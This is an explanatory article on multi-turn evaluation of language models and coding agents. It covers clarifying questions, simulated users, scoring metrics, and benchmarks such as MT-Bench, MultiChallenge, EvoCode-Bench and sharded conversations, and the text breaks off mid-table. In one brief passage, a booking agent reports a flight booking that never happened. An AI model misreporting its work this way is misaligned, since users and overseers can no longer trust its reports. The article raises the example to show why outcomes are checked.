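# Multi-turn evaluation of conversational and agentic language models, including clarifying questions

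## What a multi-turn evaluation consists of

Multi-turn evaluation means testing a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, over a conversation of several messages. In the most common kind of test, the tester sends the whole task in one message, the model replies once, and the tester marks the reply. People at work seldom write such a complete message. They start with a short request, read the reply, add a condition they forgot, and sometimes change their minds. In a multi-turn test, the tester tries to reproduce some of this by spreading the task over several messages, or by leaving something out and recording whether the model asks for it.

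Leaving something out of a request matters most with agents, which are language models that can act through tools over many steps, for example by running commands or editing files. A coding agent that misreads a request may rewrite a dozen files before anybody looks, whereas a chatbot would only produce a paragraph of unhelpful text. A clarifying question, which the model asks the user to get missing information or settle an ambiguity, might prevent those edits with only a short interruption.

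### The parts, in one small example

For example, a developer asks a model to "add retries to the download function", which fetches a file from the internet and gives up the first time the connection fails. The developer wants the function to try up to three times, with a pause between attempts, but to retry only when the server is slow or broken. If the file does not exist, the function should report that at once.

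In a single-turn test, all of this goes into the message. The tester puts a copy of the code on an isolated machine and passes the message to the agent, which reads the code, edits the function and reports that it has finished. The tester then runs unit tests, short programs that call the function and check what it does. One test might set up a fake server that fails twice and then delivers the file. Another might set up a server that returns a "file not found" error, and count how many times the function tries.

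The agent in this test has two layers: the model, and the harness, which is the software that gives the model tools and instructions and runs it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding harness. The harness sends the model the conversation so far, and the model either writes a message to the user or requests a tool call, such as listing a directory. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user. A score therefore measures the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. In another harness, the same model may have different tools, and perhaps none for asking the user a question.

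A turn is everything from the user's message to the agent's closing message. Bolin uses the word this way, and so does Anthropic in the glossary for its harness, Claude Code. A turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. Some writers instead count every step of the loop as a turn, so a "fifty-turn" test may involve a user who spoke once. The count also depends on how the agent asks questions. It can end its turn with a question, or it can send the question through an ask tool, get the answer and continue working in the same turn.

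The environment is everything the agent can inspect and change. Here it is the code, the installed packages and the machine they run on. Testers reset it to the same starting state before each run. The trajectory is the full record of messages and actions in a run, and the outcome is the state of the environment at the end. Anthropic illustrates the difference with a booking agent that says it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. In the retry example, the message "I added retries and everything works" is part of the trajectory, while the edited file is the outcome.

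The last component is the verifier, the tests or rubric used to decide whether the result is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, explained that comparing a program's text with a reference answer works badly because a great many differently written programs do the same thing. They ran unit tests instead, and most coding benchmarks still do. But tests can reject a valid solution that the tester did not foresee, and Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, argue that tests capture only a narrow notion of correctness. A patch can pass every test and still be bloated and hard to review. For qualities that no short program can check, testers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, usually against a written rubric. An LLM judge can score free text,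 but its verdicts can vary from run to run, and somebody has to compare them with human judgements before relying on them.

A multi-turn test keeps all these parts and adds a source of user messages. Suppose the developer's first message now contains only the six-word request. Only the user knows the rest (three attempts, no retry for a missing file). Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, call this information asymmetry and regard it as essential, since an assistant that already has everything can finish the task without talking to anyone. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) writes a task as a triple (g, s₀, V), where g is the user's goal, s₀ the starting state and V the validator, or verifier. The agent and the user then act in the environment, and each run produces one trajectory.

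For ordinary tests, Anthropic advises that the task description should make clear everything the verifier checks. An agent should not fail because the tests look for a file in a location the description didn't specify. A test of clarifying questions deliberately breaks this rule by withholding information. The fake server counts to three, but that number isn't in the request, so the task is fair only if the agent can get it from the code or the user.

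### Why a fixed script stops fitting

The developer would reply differently to each of three agents given the six-word request. The first asks how many attempts the developer wants and for which errors. The second writes a function that tries five times regardless of the error, and reports that it has finished. The third finds two download functions in the code and changes the wrong one.

Suppose the tester has only a recording of the conversation with the second agent, in which the developer next says that five is too many and that the function should not retry when the file is missing. This would be an odd reply to the first agent, because nobody in that conversation had mentioned five. The third agent would learn the rule about missing files, but not that it had edited the wrong function. A message that no longer fits can therefore hurt one agent and help another, and the tester may not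 be able to tell which has happened.

The first user message u₁ can be the same for every model, but the second depends on u₁ and the reply r₁, and each later message depends on everything before it. If each reply could take only four materially different forms, five replies would allow 4⁵ = 1,024 different conversations. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) also describes the space of possible trajectories as combinatorially large.

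A scripted user turn may not fit what the model has said or done, a problem that predates coding agents. *Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) described it for systems that answer a series of questions about a text. One scripted question was whether a man retired after his mumps diagnosis, which followed naturally from a recorded answer that mentioned mumps. But a model had answered the previous question with a different passage, about a recuperation in Florida, and had not mentioned mumps, so the scripted question no longer fit the conversation. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) gives the coding equivalent, in which a developer's complaint that the agent committed a change too early makes no sense because the agent has not committed anything.

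Testers have four ways of dealing with this. The easiest is to keep the user's turns fixed and accept that some of them won't fit the conversation. The tester can show the model the recorded replies as if they were its own and ask only for the next reply. Every message then fits, but the model is continuing somebody else's conversation and never has to recover from its own mistakes. Or the tester can leave the model's own replies in place, and some of the later user messages will no longer fit. Fixed turns suit tasks where the next message hardly depends on the last reply, and they give every model the same user messages. They work poorly for studying clarifying questions, because a script contains no answer to a question that its writer did not expect.

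A user simulator is a program, usually another language model, that plays the user and answers the agent. The tester tells it what the developer wants, and it writes each message based on the conversation so far. Simulators vary considerably in how much freedom they have. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of clarification in coding, uses a simulated user that works much like a lookup table. If the sorting rule has been removed from the task and the agent asks about order, the stored reply is to sort descending, and every agent that asks gets that reply. A freer simulator can also object to a bad edit or react to a surprise. But it can forget a condition or reveal it before the agent has asked, so that the agent fails or passes because of the simulator's error. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* treats separating simulator failures from agent failures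 as a central problem, distinct from whether simulated users resemble people.

Replay is a middle option between a script and a free simulator. In *SWE-Together* (2026), for example, a simulator gives a real developer's recorded requests to a new agent when they fit the situation.

The remaining option is to recruit real people. Dou and colleagues call human studies the gold standard, but also costly, slow and hard to repeat, since the next round will have different participants. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) similarly say in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* that real users produce the most natural conversations but make an evaluation harder to scale and reproduce. Comparing agents is also difficult because a developer who has done the task once with one agent will probably write a better first message to the next.

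### Ambiguity and missing information

The six-word request has two defects. "The download function" is ambiguous if the code contains one function for single files and another for whole folders. The number of attempts is missing information rather than an ambiguity, because no reading of the sentence supplies it.

Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, place ambiguity and missing information at different stages of solving a problem. The first stage is to turn the words into a definite problem, with known quantities, unknown quantities and relations between them. Ambiguity arises at this stage, when the words could describe several such problems, each of which may be solvable. The second stage is to solve the problem, which missing information makes impossible. In their example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question of how many she has left is clear but can't be answered without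 knowing how many she had at first.

In code, missing information doesn't always stop the work. The calculation can't be done without the number of eggs, but an agent that isn't told the number of attempts can write "5" and the program will run. There is no error message, so the gap may stay hidden until the verifier or the user finds it. The two defects also mix. If the developer had asked for "three retries", the number would be there, but it would still be unclear whether the first attempt counts as one of them.

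Contradiction is usually listed alongside these. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025), which deals with defective descriptions of coding tasks, calls a description contradictory if some of its statements conflict, and incomplete if it fails to define the response to every realizable class of input and situation. Nearly everything people type is incomplete by that strict standard, so a tester has to decide which gaps matter. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) define a blocker as a gap, ambiguity or contradiction that prevents correct completion, and they include only blockers that the agent cannot resolve by searching or guessing. This restriction is sensible because some gaps don't need a question. If the upload function in the next file already makes three attempts, a competent agent may reasonably copy it, and asking about the number of attempts would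 only waste the developer's time.

### What to score

Scoring the final result is the simplest choice. The unit tests run once, at the end, and any route to correct code is acceptable. This helps when conversations diverge, but it ignores what happened along the way. Wang and colleagues complain that pass-or-fail scoring reduces the quality of communication to a single bit.

Scoring each turn shows where a conversation went wrong. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark of agents in changing environments, checks the agent's work whenever the agent messages the user, and releases the next user message only if the check succeeds. This also avoids the divergence problem, because the script continues only if the agent has reached the state the next message was written for. However, an agent that fails the first turn never reaches the second, so the test can't show whether it could have recovered.

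Neither method shows much about how well an agent asks questions. Suppose one agent asks how many attempts the developer wants, another guesses three and happens to be right, and a third asks eleven questions, ten of which it could have answered by reading the code. All three deliver the same function and pass. Trinh and colleagues therefore also score the questions on whether they address a real blocker and how many of the blockers they resolve. Evaluators need to list the blockers beforehand, and they should report this score alongside the task result, since an agent can ask an excellent question and then ignore the answer.

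### One success in k, or k out of k

Agents can behave differently each time they attempt a task, so testers run each task several times. Testers can summarize the results with two measures that are easy to confuse. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, while pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, for work where consistency matters.

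Suppose an agent gets the retry task right 70% of the time, and the runs are independent. The probability that three runs all fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, so pass@3 is 97.3%. The probability that all three succeed is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so pass^3 is 34.3%. Both measures equal 70% for a single run, and the gap between them widens as k grows.

In practice nobody knows the 70%. The tester makes n runs, counts c successes, and considers every way of drawing k runs from the n. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the estimates for one task are:

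pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With seven successes in ten runs and k = 3, these come to 99.2% and 29.2%. They differ from the figures above because ten runs are a sample; over many such samples, the estimates average out to the true values. Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate straight into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives a biased estimate. The formulas apply only when the runs are separate attempts at the same task. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against mistaking n for the number of test cases applied to one attempt, which measures something else.

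A benchmark averages these numbers over its tasks, so agents that behave quite differently can have the same average score. One agent might succeed 70% of the time on every task, while another always succeeds on seven tasks in ten and never on the other three. Both have a single-run score of 70%, but the first has a pass@3 of 97.3% and a pass^3 of 34.3%, while the second has 70% on both. The second agent is much easier to work with because its user can learn which tasks to give it.

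Which metric to use depends on who picks out the successful run. Chen and colleagues note that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle, which has the unit tests, choose the best of k attempts. A developer with a thorough test suite has something like that oracle, and can run the agent three times and keep whatever passes. Without such tests, the developer has three plausible versions of the download function and no quick way to choose between them. A high pass@k is also poor reassurance for people who rely on an agent in conversation, because they would have to answer the same questions in each attempt, and a customer whose booking the agent has wrongly cancelled gets no benefit from the two runs that would have gone well.

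In tests with a simulated user, pass^k also counts the simulator's mistakes against the agent. If the simulator caused one run in twenty to fail, a flawless agent would score 0.95⁸, or about 66%, on pass^8.

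## Benchmarks in which the user's turns are fixed in advance

The simplest multi-turn tests send every model the same prewritten user messages, regardless of how it replies. Researchers have used this design since 2023, first for chat and more recently for coding agents that follow up to fifteen successive instructions on the same code.

### Two questions and a judge

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. In one, the user asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then asks the model to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. In another, the user gives the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, asks for f(2), and then asks which x makes f(x) zero. (Since f(2) is 0, a model that got the first part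 right already has the answer to the second.)

A short program can't grade a blog post, so GPT-4 served as an LLM judge. It either picked the better of two models' answers or scored each answer out of ten. Its verdicts were checked against about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on the answers of six models. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random guessing. Agreement was nearly 100% when one model was much better than the other, but only about 70% when the two were close, which is when testers most need a reliable judge.

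The judges also had biases. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 24%. Inconsistent verdicts usually favoured whichever answer came first. Zheng and colleagues also padded 23 answers by repeating a list in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so only 9% of the time. GPT-4 also seemed to rate its own answers higher, though there was too little data to be sure. In mathematics, it marked wrong answers as correct in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems it could solve itself. This fell to 3 in 20 when it solved the problem first and was shown that solution while grading.

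When the two turns were in separate prompts, the judge had trouble finding the earlier reply that the user was referring to, so Zheng and colleagues put the whole conversation in one prompt.

MT-Bench left little room for improvement, as GPT-4 already scored 8.99 out of 10 in the original paper. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) compared 20 leading models and found that MT-Bench could confidently tell apart only 22.6% of the pairs. Arena-Hard, a new benchmark from the same group that made MT-Bench, could tell apart 87.4% using 500 demanding requests from real users. But each request is a single message, so Arena-Hard does not test a second turn as MT-Bench does.

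### One reply to a finished conversation

In *MultiChallenge*, Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations that strong models still got wrong. The benchmark, made at Scale AI, has 273 conversations of up to ten turns, with both sides' messages written in advance. The model under test writes only the reply to the last user message.

The conversations cover four kinds of difficulty:

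- Instruction retention: a user planning a children's film festival says at the start that no film may have a UK age rating of 15 or 18. Several messages later, the user asks for historical films, and the limit still applies.
- Inference memory: a user looking for a restaurant mentions that his girlfriend is allergic to nuts, and later asks for dessert recipes for her without repeating it.
- Reliable versioned editing: a user who has changed a schedule several times asks to go back to an earlier version, which the model has to identify and copy correctly before editing it.
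- Self-coherence: the model has explained that an e-reader must be registered once it is on Wi-Fi. The user later assumes that only choosing a book is left, and the model should mention the missing step instead of agreeing.

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues made the conversations by having one language model plan how to provoke a mistake and another play the user. A third, drawn at random from six leading models, replied. If the planner spotted a failure, the conversation went to human editors, who kept it only if at least three of the six models failed on it. The editors changed about a quarter of the text. Starting from a generated draft cut their time per test from 154 minutes to 74.

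When an LLM judge read the whole conversation to mark the replies, it agreed with human raters only 37% of the time. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues suspect that the judges could not mark these tests because they could not pass them either. So for each test a person wrote a yes/no question that the judge could answer from the final reply alone, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contains nuts. Agreement rose to 94%. However, such a narrow question can pass an unhelpful reply, such as one that contains no recipes.

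When the benchmark launched, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 41.4%, followed by o1-preview at 37.2%, while GPT-4o scored 12.5%. These scores are low partly because the editors had discarded conversations that most of these same models handled well. Longer conversations were not visibly harder than short ones. At least at these lengths (five turns and about 1,200 words on average), the hard part seems to be working out which earlier detail matters.

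Scores have since roughly doubled, though the old and new figures are not strictly comparable. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) describes a new judge model and revisions to 54 of the tests. The best model on its list, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 65.7%, and Gupta and Siegel wondered whether 66% might be a ceiling for current methods. Later models have scored higher. Scale Labs, which runs the leaderboard, now lists GPT 6.1 Sol at 82.0%, Gemini 4 Argon at 78.7% and Muse Spark at 75.5%. The margins of error are four to five points either way, so these three are not clearly separated. Versioned editing was still the hardest category in March 2026, when the best model scored 57.5% on it.

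Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. In the fuller table in Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge*, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 56.0% without extended reasoning and 37.2% with the maximum amount. It is strange for the score to be lower with more reasoning, and I would suspect a problem with the set-up before one with the model's memory.

### One workspace, up to fifteen instructions

*EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the fixed script to coding agents. The benchmark has 26 tasks of 5 to 15 rounds each, 227 rounds in all, and each round is one turn. The agent keeps the same workspace and conversation for the whole task, so an awkward file format it picks in round 1 is still there in round 9 unless the agent changes it.

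Schmid's *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* describes one of the tasks, which involves a command-line tool that runs a series of build jobs. In round 1 the user wants the tool to keep running unrelated jobs when one job fails. In round 5 the user instead wants it to start no new jobs after a failure unless someone sets an option that restores the old behaviour.

After each round, the tester runs tests for every requirement that still applies, old or new. The tests check only what the program does. The agent scores 1 for the round if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. A 0 ends the run, and the remaining rounds also count as 0.

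MT@4 combines four separate runs. A round earns credit if at least one of the four runs passed it, and Shen and colleagues average this over the rounds of each task and then over the tasks:

MT@4 = (1/T) Σₜ (1/Nₜ) Σᵢ maxₐ r(t, a, i)

Here T is the number of tasks, Nₜ is the number of rounds in task t, and r(t, a, i) is the score, 1 or 0, that run a received in round i. Because a run stops at its first failure, the run that passes the most rounds determines the task's score. If four runs of an eight-round task pass 2, 5, 0 and 3 rounds, the task scores 5/8, or 62.5%, although the average run passed 31% of the rounds. Like pass@k, MT@4 overstates how well an agent will do for a user who has only one attempt.

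Shen and colleagues also measured a single-round rate by completing all earlier rounds with a reference solution and giving the agent one attempt at the next. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best single-round rate of the 13 agents, 78.9%, but came third on MT@4 with 44.0%, behind Claude Opus 4.7 (54.0%) and GPT-5.5 (52.4%). The ten-point gap between first and third equals fewer than three of the 26 tasks, so a different selection of tasks could easily change the order at the top. OpenHands' *EvoClaw*, a benchmark of continuous software development, shows a similar gap between isolated and continuous work. Leading agents often score above 80% on isolated tasks, but the best system in the benchmark's first release reached 38% overall.

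### What the stopping rule does to the numbers

A rule that ends the run at the first failure produces a large gap by itself, even if the agent's earlier work does no damage. Shen and colleagues attribute much of the gap between 78.9% and 44.0% to such damage. Suppose an agent passes every round with probability 0.789, however messy its code has become. On a nine-round task, about the average length, it will pass an average of 0.789 + 0.789² + … + 0.789⁹ ≈ 3.3 rounds, for a score of 37%. Taking the best of four runs would raise the score to 74% if the runs failed independently, but would leave it at 37% if they always failed at the same round. The observed 44.0% lies between these two scores, so the comparison can't settle how much harm the earlier code did.

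As further evidence, Shen and colleagues report that agents starting from the reference solution could solve 57% of the rounds counted as failed in the long runs. However, they count 21,234 failed rounds and only 3,342 failed runs, and a run can fail only once, so the agents must never have attempted most of these rounds. Solving them from the reference solution is weak evidence about the condition of the agents' own code.

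The pass rate by round, averaged over the 13 agents, drops from 46.7% in round 1 to 21.3% in round 5. All 26 tasks have at least five rounds, so the mix of tasks doesn't explain the drop. But the stopping rule prevents the rate from rising between rounds. Dividing each round's rate by the previous round's gives the share of cases still running that passed that round.

| Round | Passed in at least one of four runs | Share of the previous round's survivors |
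|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.7% | – |
| 2 | 36.4% | 78% |
| 3 | 26.9% | 74% |
| 4 | 22.8% | 85% |
| 5 | 21.3% | 93% |

Most failures come early. In 53% of agent-task pairs, all four runs failed in round 1, so the agent never received a second message. Survival improves after round 3, probably because the weaker agents and harder tasks have dropped out by then.

Consistency also falls quickly. All four runs passed in 31.4% of the pairings in round 1, but in 7.7% by round 3.

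Shen and colleagues labeled 87–90% of the failures as cases where the agent had not implemented something the user required. This conflicts with Schmid's conclusion that agents fail mainly by breaking things that used to work. Such breakage was more common among the strongest agents, at 18% of their failures in later rounds.

Schmid also objects to the all-or-nothing scoring, under which an agent can pass 98% of the tests and still fail the round, with no chance to recover. A real developer would report the bug, and the agent might well fix it in a minute. The score also depends heavily on when a difficult requirement appears. In a fifteen-round task, an agent loses fourteen rounds of credit if it fails in round 2, but only one if it fails in round 15.

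Shen and colleagues considered two alternatives to stopping. If they let the agent continue with broken code, nobody could tell whether a later failure came from the new instruction or from earlier errors. If they repaired the code with the reference solution, the agent would no longer be building on its own work. Stopping at least identifies the first round in which the code no longer met the requirements. They suggest that anyone interested in recovery measure it separately, which seems right to me, although recovery is a large part of what people want from an agent they work with all day.

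### When the turns are separate tasks

Laban and colleagues have a more basic objection to many multi-turn benchmarks. They call the conversations "episodic", meaning that each turn adds a subtask which a tester could mark separately. The model has to remember some context, but it never has to piece together one task from several incomplete messages. They illustrate this with translation. Two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, translated German documents of ten sentences, either all at once or with two more sentences arriving in each turn. Neither did worse when the text arrived gradually, presumably because each pair of sentences was a small job of its own. (With tasks that don't divide like this, revealing the request in pieces did considerable harm.)

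The objection applies to much of MT-Bench, where the second message is usually a complete request about the first answer. It applies less to MultiChallenge, where a request for dessert recipes depends on an allergy mentioned much earlier. Still, the allergy is in the text, so the model only has to notice that it matters.

EvoCode-Bench is less like a series of separate tasks. In the last round of its fifteen-round example, the agent is asked for little more than a different checksum method and one new data operation, but the tests cover everything still required from the previous fourteen rounds. In 16 of the 26 tasks, the later instructions are terse, and the agent has to work out the details from the conversation and the code. Agents averaged 20.9% on these tasks and 20.7% on the six with full instructions in every round, though the two groups differ in other ways.

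In all three benchmarks, a model that asks the user a question gets no answer. If an agent ended round 1 of EvoCode-Bench by asking which file format the user prefers, the tests would run on its unfinished code and the evaluation would end there. In MT-Bench, the model would receive the same second message whether or not it had asked a question. Tuning an agent to do well on such tests would, if anything, train it not to ask.

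In return, a script gives the tester control at a low price. LMSYS put the cost of evaluating a model on MT-Bench at about $10. There is no simulated user to pay for or check, and the tester can send exactly the same messages to a new model a year later. Some scripted tests are still expensive because of the work the agents do. In EvoCode-Bench, the agents' long runs used 24.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

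Shen and colleagues send the next instruction only after the agent has passed the current tests, much as in *Gaia2*, so that the prewritten messages still fit the agent's work. Their instructions also describe only what the program should do, not how to write it, so the same script works for agents that have written quite different code.

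## Experiments that give the same task whole or in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, first released in May 2025, Laban and colleagues split tasks from well-known single-turn benchmarks into pieces. They designed the test so that no message would be a self-contained subtask. A model got each task either whole, in one message, or piece by piece over several turns. The same verifier scored both versions, so the two scores are directly comparable. The paper won one of two Outstanding Paper awards at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, 2026).

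### Cutting a task into shards

One of the tasks is a school maths problem. Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants to have 60. Eight melt every hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. Laban and colleagues split the problem into five pieces, which they call shards. In slightly different words, the shards are:

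1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is against his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 of them.
5. Two melt every quarter of an hour.

The first shard always states the goal. Each later shard adds one fact, and the later shards have to make sense in any order. After the fourth shard, the problem looks complete and the obvious answer is three hours. That answer assumes that nothing melts, so a model that gives it will have to correct it one message later.

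GPT-4o first split each instruction into pieces, called shards, and reworded them to sound like something a person would type. Laban and colleagues dropped any instruction that produced fewer than three shards. To check that nothing was lost, they ran each task ten times in its original wording, ten times with all the shards in one message, and ten times with the shards shuffled in one message. They kept an instruction only if both shard versions scored at least 80% of the original's score. Finally, two of the researchers read every remaining instruction and edited the shards where needed. This took about three hours of work per 100 instructions.

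### The simulated conversation

The shards can reach the model in several ways:

- FULL: one message with the original instruction.
- CONCAT: one message with all the shards as a bulleted list.
- SHARDED: the first shard on its own, then at most one more in each turn.
- RECAP: a SHARDED conversation, followed by one more message that repeats all the shards.
- SNOWBALL: like SHARDED, except that every message also repeats the shards the model has already seen.

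FULL and SHARDED differ in both wording and number of turns. CONCAT uses SHARDED's wording in a single turn, which separates the effects of these two differences.

In SHARDED, GPT-4o-mini simulates the user. It receives all the shards and the conversation so far, and picks the shard that fits best. If the model under test asks whether any snowballs melt, the simulated user should reveal the fifth shard next. The model under test gets no notice that more messages will follow.

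GPT-4o-mini also sorts each reply into one of seven types, which Laban and colleagues adapted from earlier work. The reply can be an answer attempt, a clarification (one short question), an interrogation (several questions), a discussion with no answer or question, a hedge (several answers for different assumptions), a refusal, or missing (an empty reply). For an answer attempt, the program extracts the answer and the verifier marks it. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or the user has no shards left, and the best answer counts. A model can therefore make up to five attempts at the snowball problem in SHARDED, but only one in FULL.

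The simulated user made few serious mistakes. When Laban and colleagues inspected a sample of conversations by hand, they judged about 98% valid and found that errors had disadvantaged the model in fewer than 2%.

Asking questions helps a model very little in this test. The user reveals at most one shard per turn, even if the model asks for five things at once, and normally reveals one even if it asks for nothing. A question can only change the order in which the facts arrive. A model that replied "go on" until the user had finished would do as well as one that asked excellent questions, so SHARDED measures whether a model can wait and put the pieces together, but is a poor measure of whether it knows what to ask.

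### How much the models lost

The main experiment had six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling other software through its programming interface ("actions"), solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarizing documents. It used about 600 instructions and 15 models, from small open ones to o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each of the FULL, CONCAT and SHARDED settings. This produced more than 200,000 conversations and cost about $5,000.

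On average the models lost 39% of their FULL score in SHARDED. In CONCAT they kept 95% of it, so the rewording explains little of the loss. (The 80% filter helped here, since it had already removed instructions that did badly as a list of shards.)

The 39% is an average of relative losses, which are easy to confuse with percentage points. GPT-4o's summaries, for example, fell from 23.9 to 10.6 out of 100. That is only 13 points, but a relative loss of 56%. Laban and colleagues also mention a drop from 90% to 65%, which is 25 points, or a relative loss of 28%. That pair of numbers can't describe all six tasks, because captions and summaries score far below 90 even in FULL. Averaging the published scores over the models gives a clearer picture:

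| Task | FULL | SHARDED | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72.1 | 50.6 | 30% |
| Database queries | 87.6 | 35.6 | 59% |
| Actions | 90.0 | 50.8 | 44% |
| Maths | 87.1 | 60.4 | 31% |
| Table captions | 35.5 | 24.2 | 32% |
| Summaries | 21.9 | 14.0 | 36% |

Of the 88 combinations of model and task, 87 had a lower score in SHARDED than in FULL. Strong models lost about as large a share of their score as weak ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5%, and Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, kept 62.5%. The two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. Losses varied more between tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, lost 16% on Python functions but 63% on database queries.

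### Aptitude and unreliability

A lower average can mean that a model has become worse at everything, or that it has become less consistent. Laban and colleagues tried to separate these with two further measures. Suppose that N runs of one instruction get the scores S₁ to S_N, each between 0 and 100. Then:

average performance P = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N

aptitude A = 90th percentile of the scores

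unreliability U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude measures how well a model does in a good run, and unreliability measures the gap between a good run and a bad one. The researchers calculated both for each instruction and then averaged over instructions. Aptitude fell by 16% on average from FULL to SHARDED, while unreliability rose by 112%. The researchers concluded that models in long conversations lose mainly reliability and only a little ability.

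With pass/fail tasks, however, these measures give odd results. In ten runs where a success scores 100 and a failure 0, a percentile usually falls between two of the sorted scores, and statistical software normally interpolates between them. The 10th percentile then lies nine tenths of the way from the lowest score to the second-lowest, and the 90th lies one tenth of the way from the second-highest to the highest. With nine successes, the lowest score is 0 and the second-lowest is 100, so the 10th percentile is 90, the 90th is 100, and unreliability is 10. With six successes, the two lowest scores are both 0, so the 10th percentile is 0 and unreliability is 100.

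| Successes in ten runs | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 9 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 6 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a model goes from nine successes in ten runs to six, its unreliability rises tenfold and its aptitude stays at 100. A model that succeeds only twice still has an aptitude of 100, because on a pass/fail task aptitude roughly measures whether at least two of the ten runs succeeded. This makes it similar to pass@k. If a model's chance of success fell from 90% to 30% on every instruction, its aptitude would fall only from about 100 to 86, though most people would say it had lost a good deal of ability.

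Four of the six tasks are pass/fail, so the finding that reliability falls more than ability follows partly from the choice of measures. It is still informative, because the models could have failed consistently. Laban and colleagues point out that a model that always solved the same 60% of instructions and always failed the rest would have an average and an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. The models in the experiment instead often solved an instruction in one conversation and failed it in the next. This means that splitting a task seldom makes it impossible, and that a user whose conversation has gone wrong has a fair chance of doing better by starting again.

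### Early answers and long replies

When Laban and colleagues looked for causes in the recorded conversations, they found that models often answer too soon. On Python functions and maths, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first answered in the first fifth of the turns and 64.4 when it first answered in the last fifth, even though the models that answered early had more attempts. Part of this difference may come from the instructions, since some may both prompt a quick guess and be hard to get right.

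An early answer has to contain assumptions, and these stay in the conversation. In one maths problem about the calories in a batch of pastries, Llama 3.1 8B described four pastries unrelated to the question. It kept updating these invented details as the real ones arrived. Its final answer gave the calories for the mini blueberry muffins alone instead of the total the user wanted.

Models also seem to patch their earlier attempts when they should start over. On four of the tasks, the final answers in SHARDED were 20–300% longer than answers to the same instructions given in one message. Even the correct Python programs were 27% longer, at 850 characters compared with 668. The extra length makes code harder for developers to maintain, which the pass rate doesn't measure.

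Longer replies were also associated with lower scores. On Python functions, the conversations with the shortest replies scored 55.3 and those with the longest scored 42.5. The pattern held for five of the six tasks, with actions as the exception. Laban and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same instruction, so harder instructions can't explain it. But a model may write more because it is already confused, in which case long replies would be a symptom rather than a cause of the low scores.

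Finally, models make less use of information from the middle of the conversation. In the summary task, where new documents arrive in every turn, 20% of the citations in the eighth summary were to documents from the eighth turn, and only 8% were to documents from the second or third turn.

### Fewer pieces, repetition and zero temperature

Users rarely reveal just one fact per message, so Laban and colleagues tested larger pieces. They took 31 instructions of eight shards each and merged the shards into seven messages, then six, and so on down to one. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with one message and 49 with two, so splitting an instruction across two messages was enough to produce much of the effect.

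Laban and colleagues conclude that the number of pieces, or shards, hardly matters as long as there is more than one. This fits the results for GPT-4o-mini, whose unreliability was 45 with two shards and between 53 and 65 with more. It fits GPT-4o less well, since that model's unreliability kept rising, reaching 71 with eight shards. The instructions in this experiment were also unusually complicated, as most instructions have three to five shards, and a simple request split across two messages might do much less harm.

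Repeating the information helps, but not enough. Laban and colleagues tried this with two models on the four pass/fail tasks:

| Model | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | SNOWBALL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
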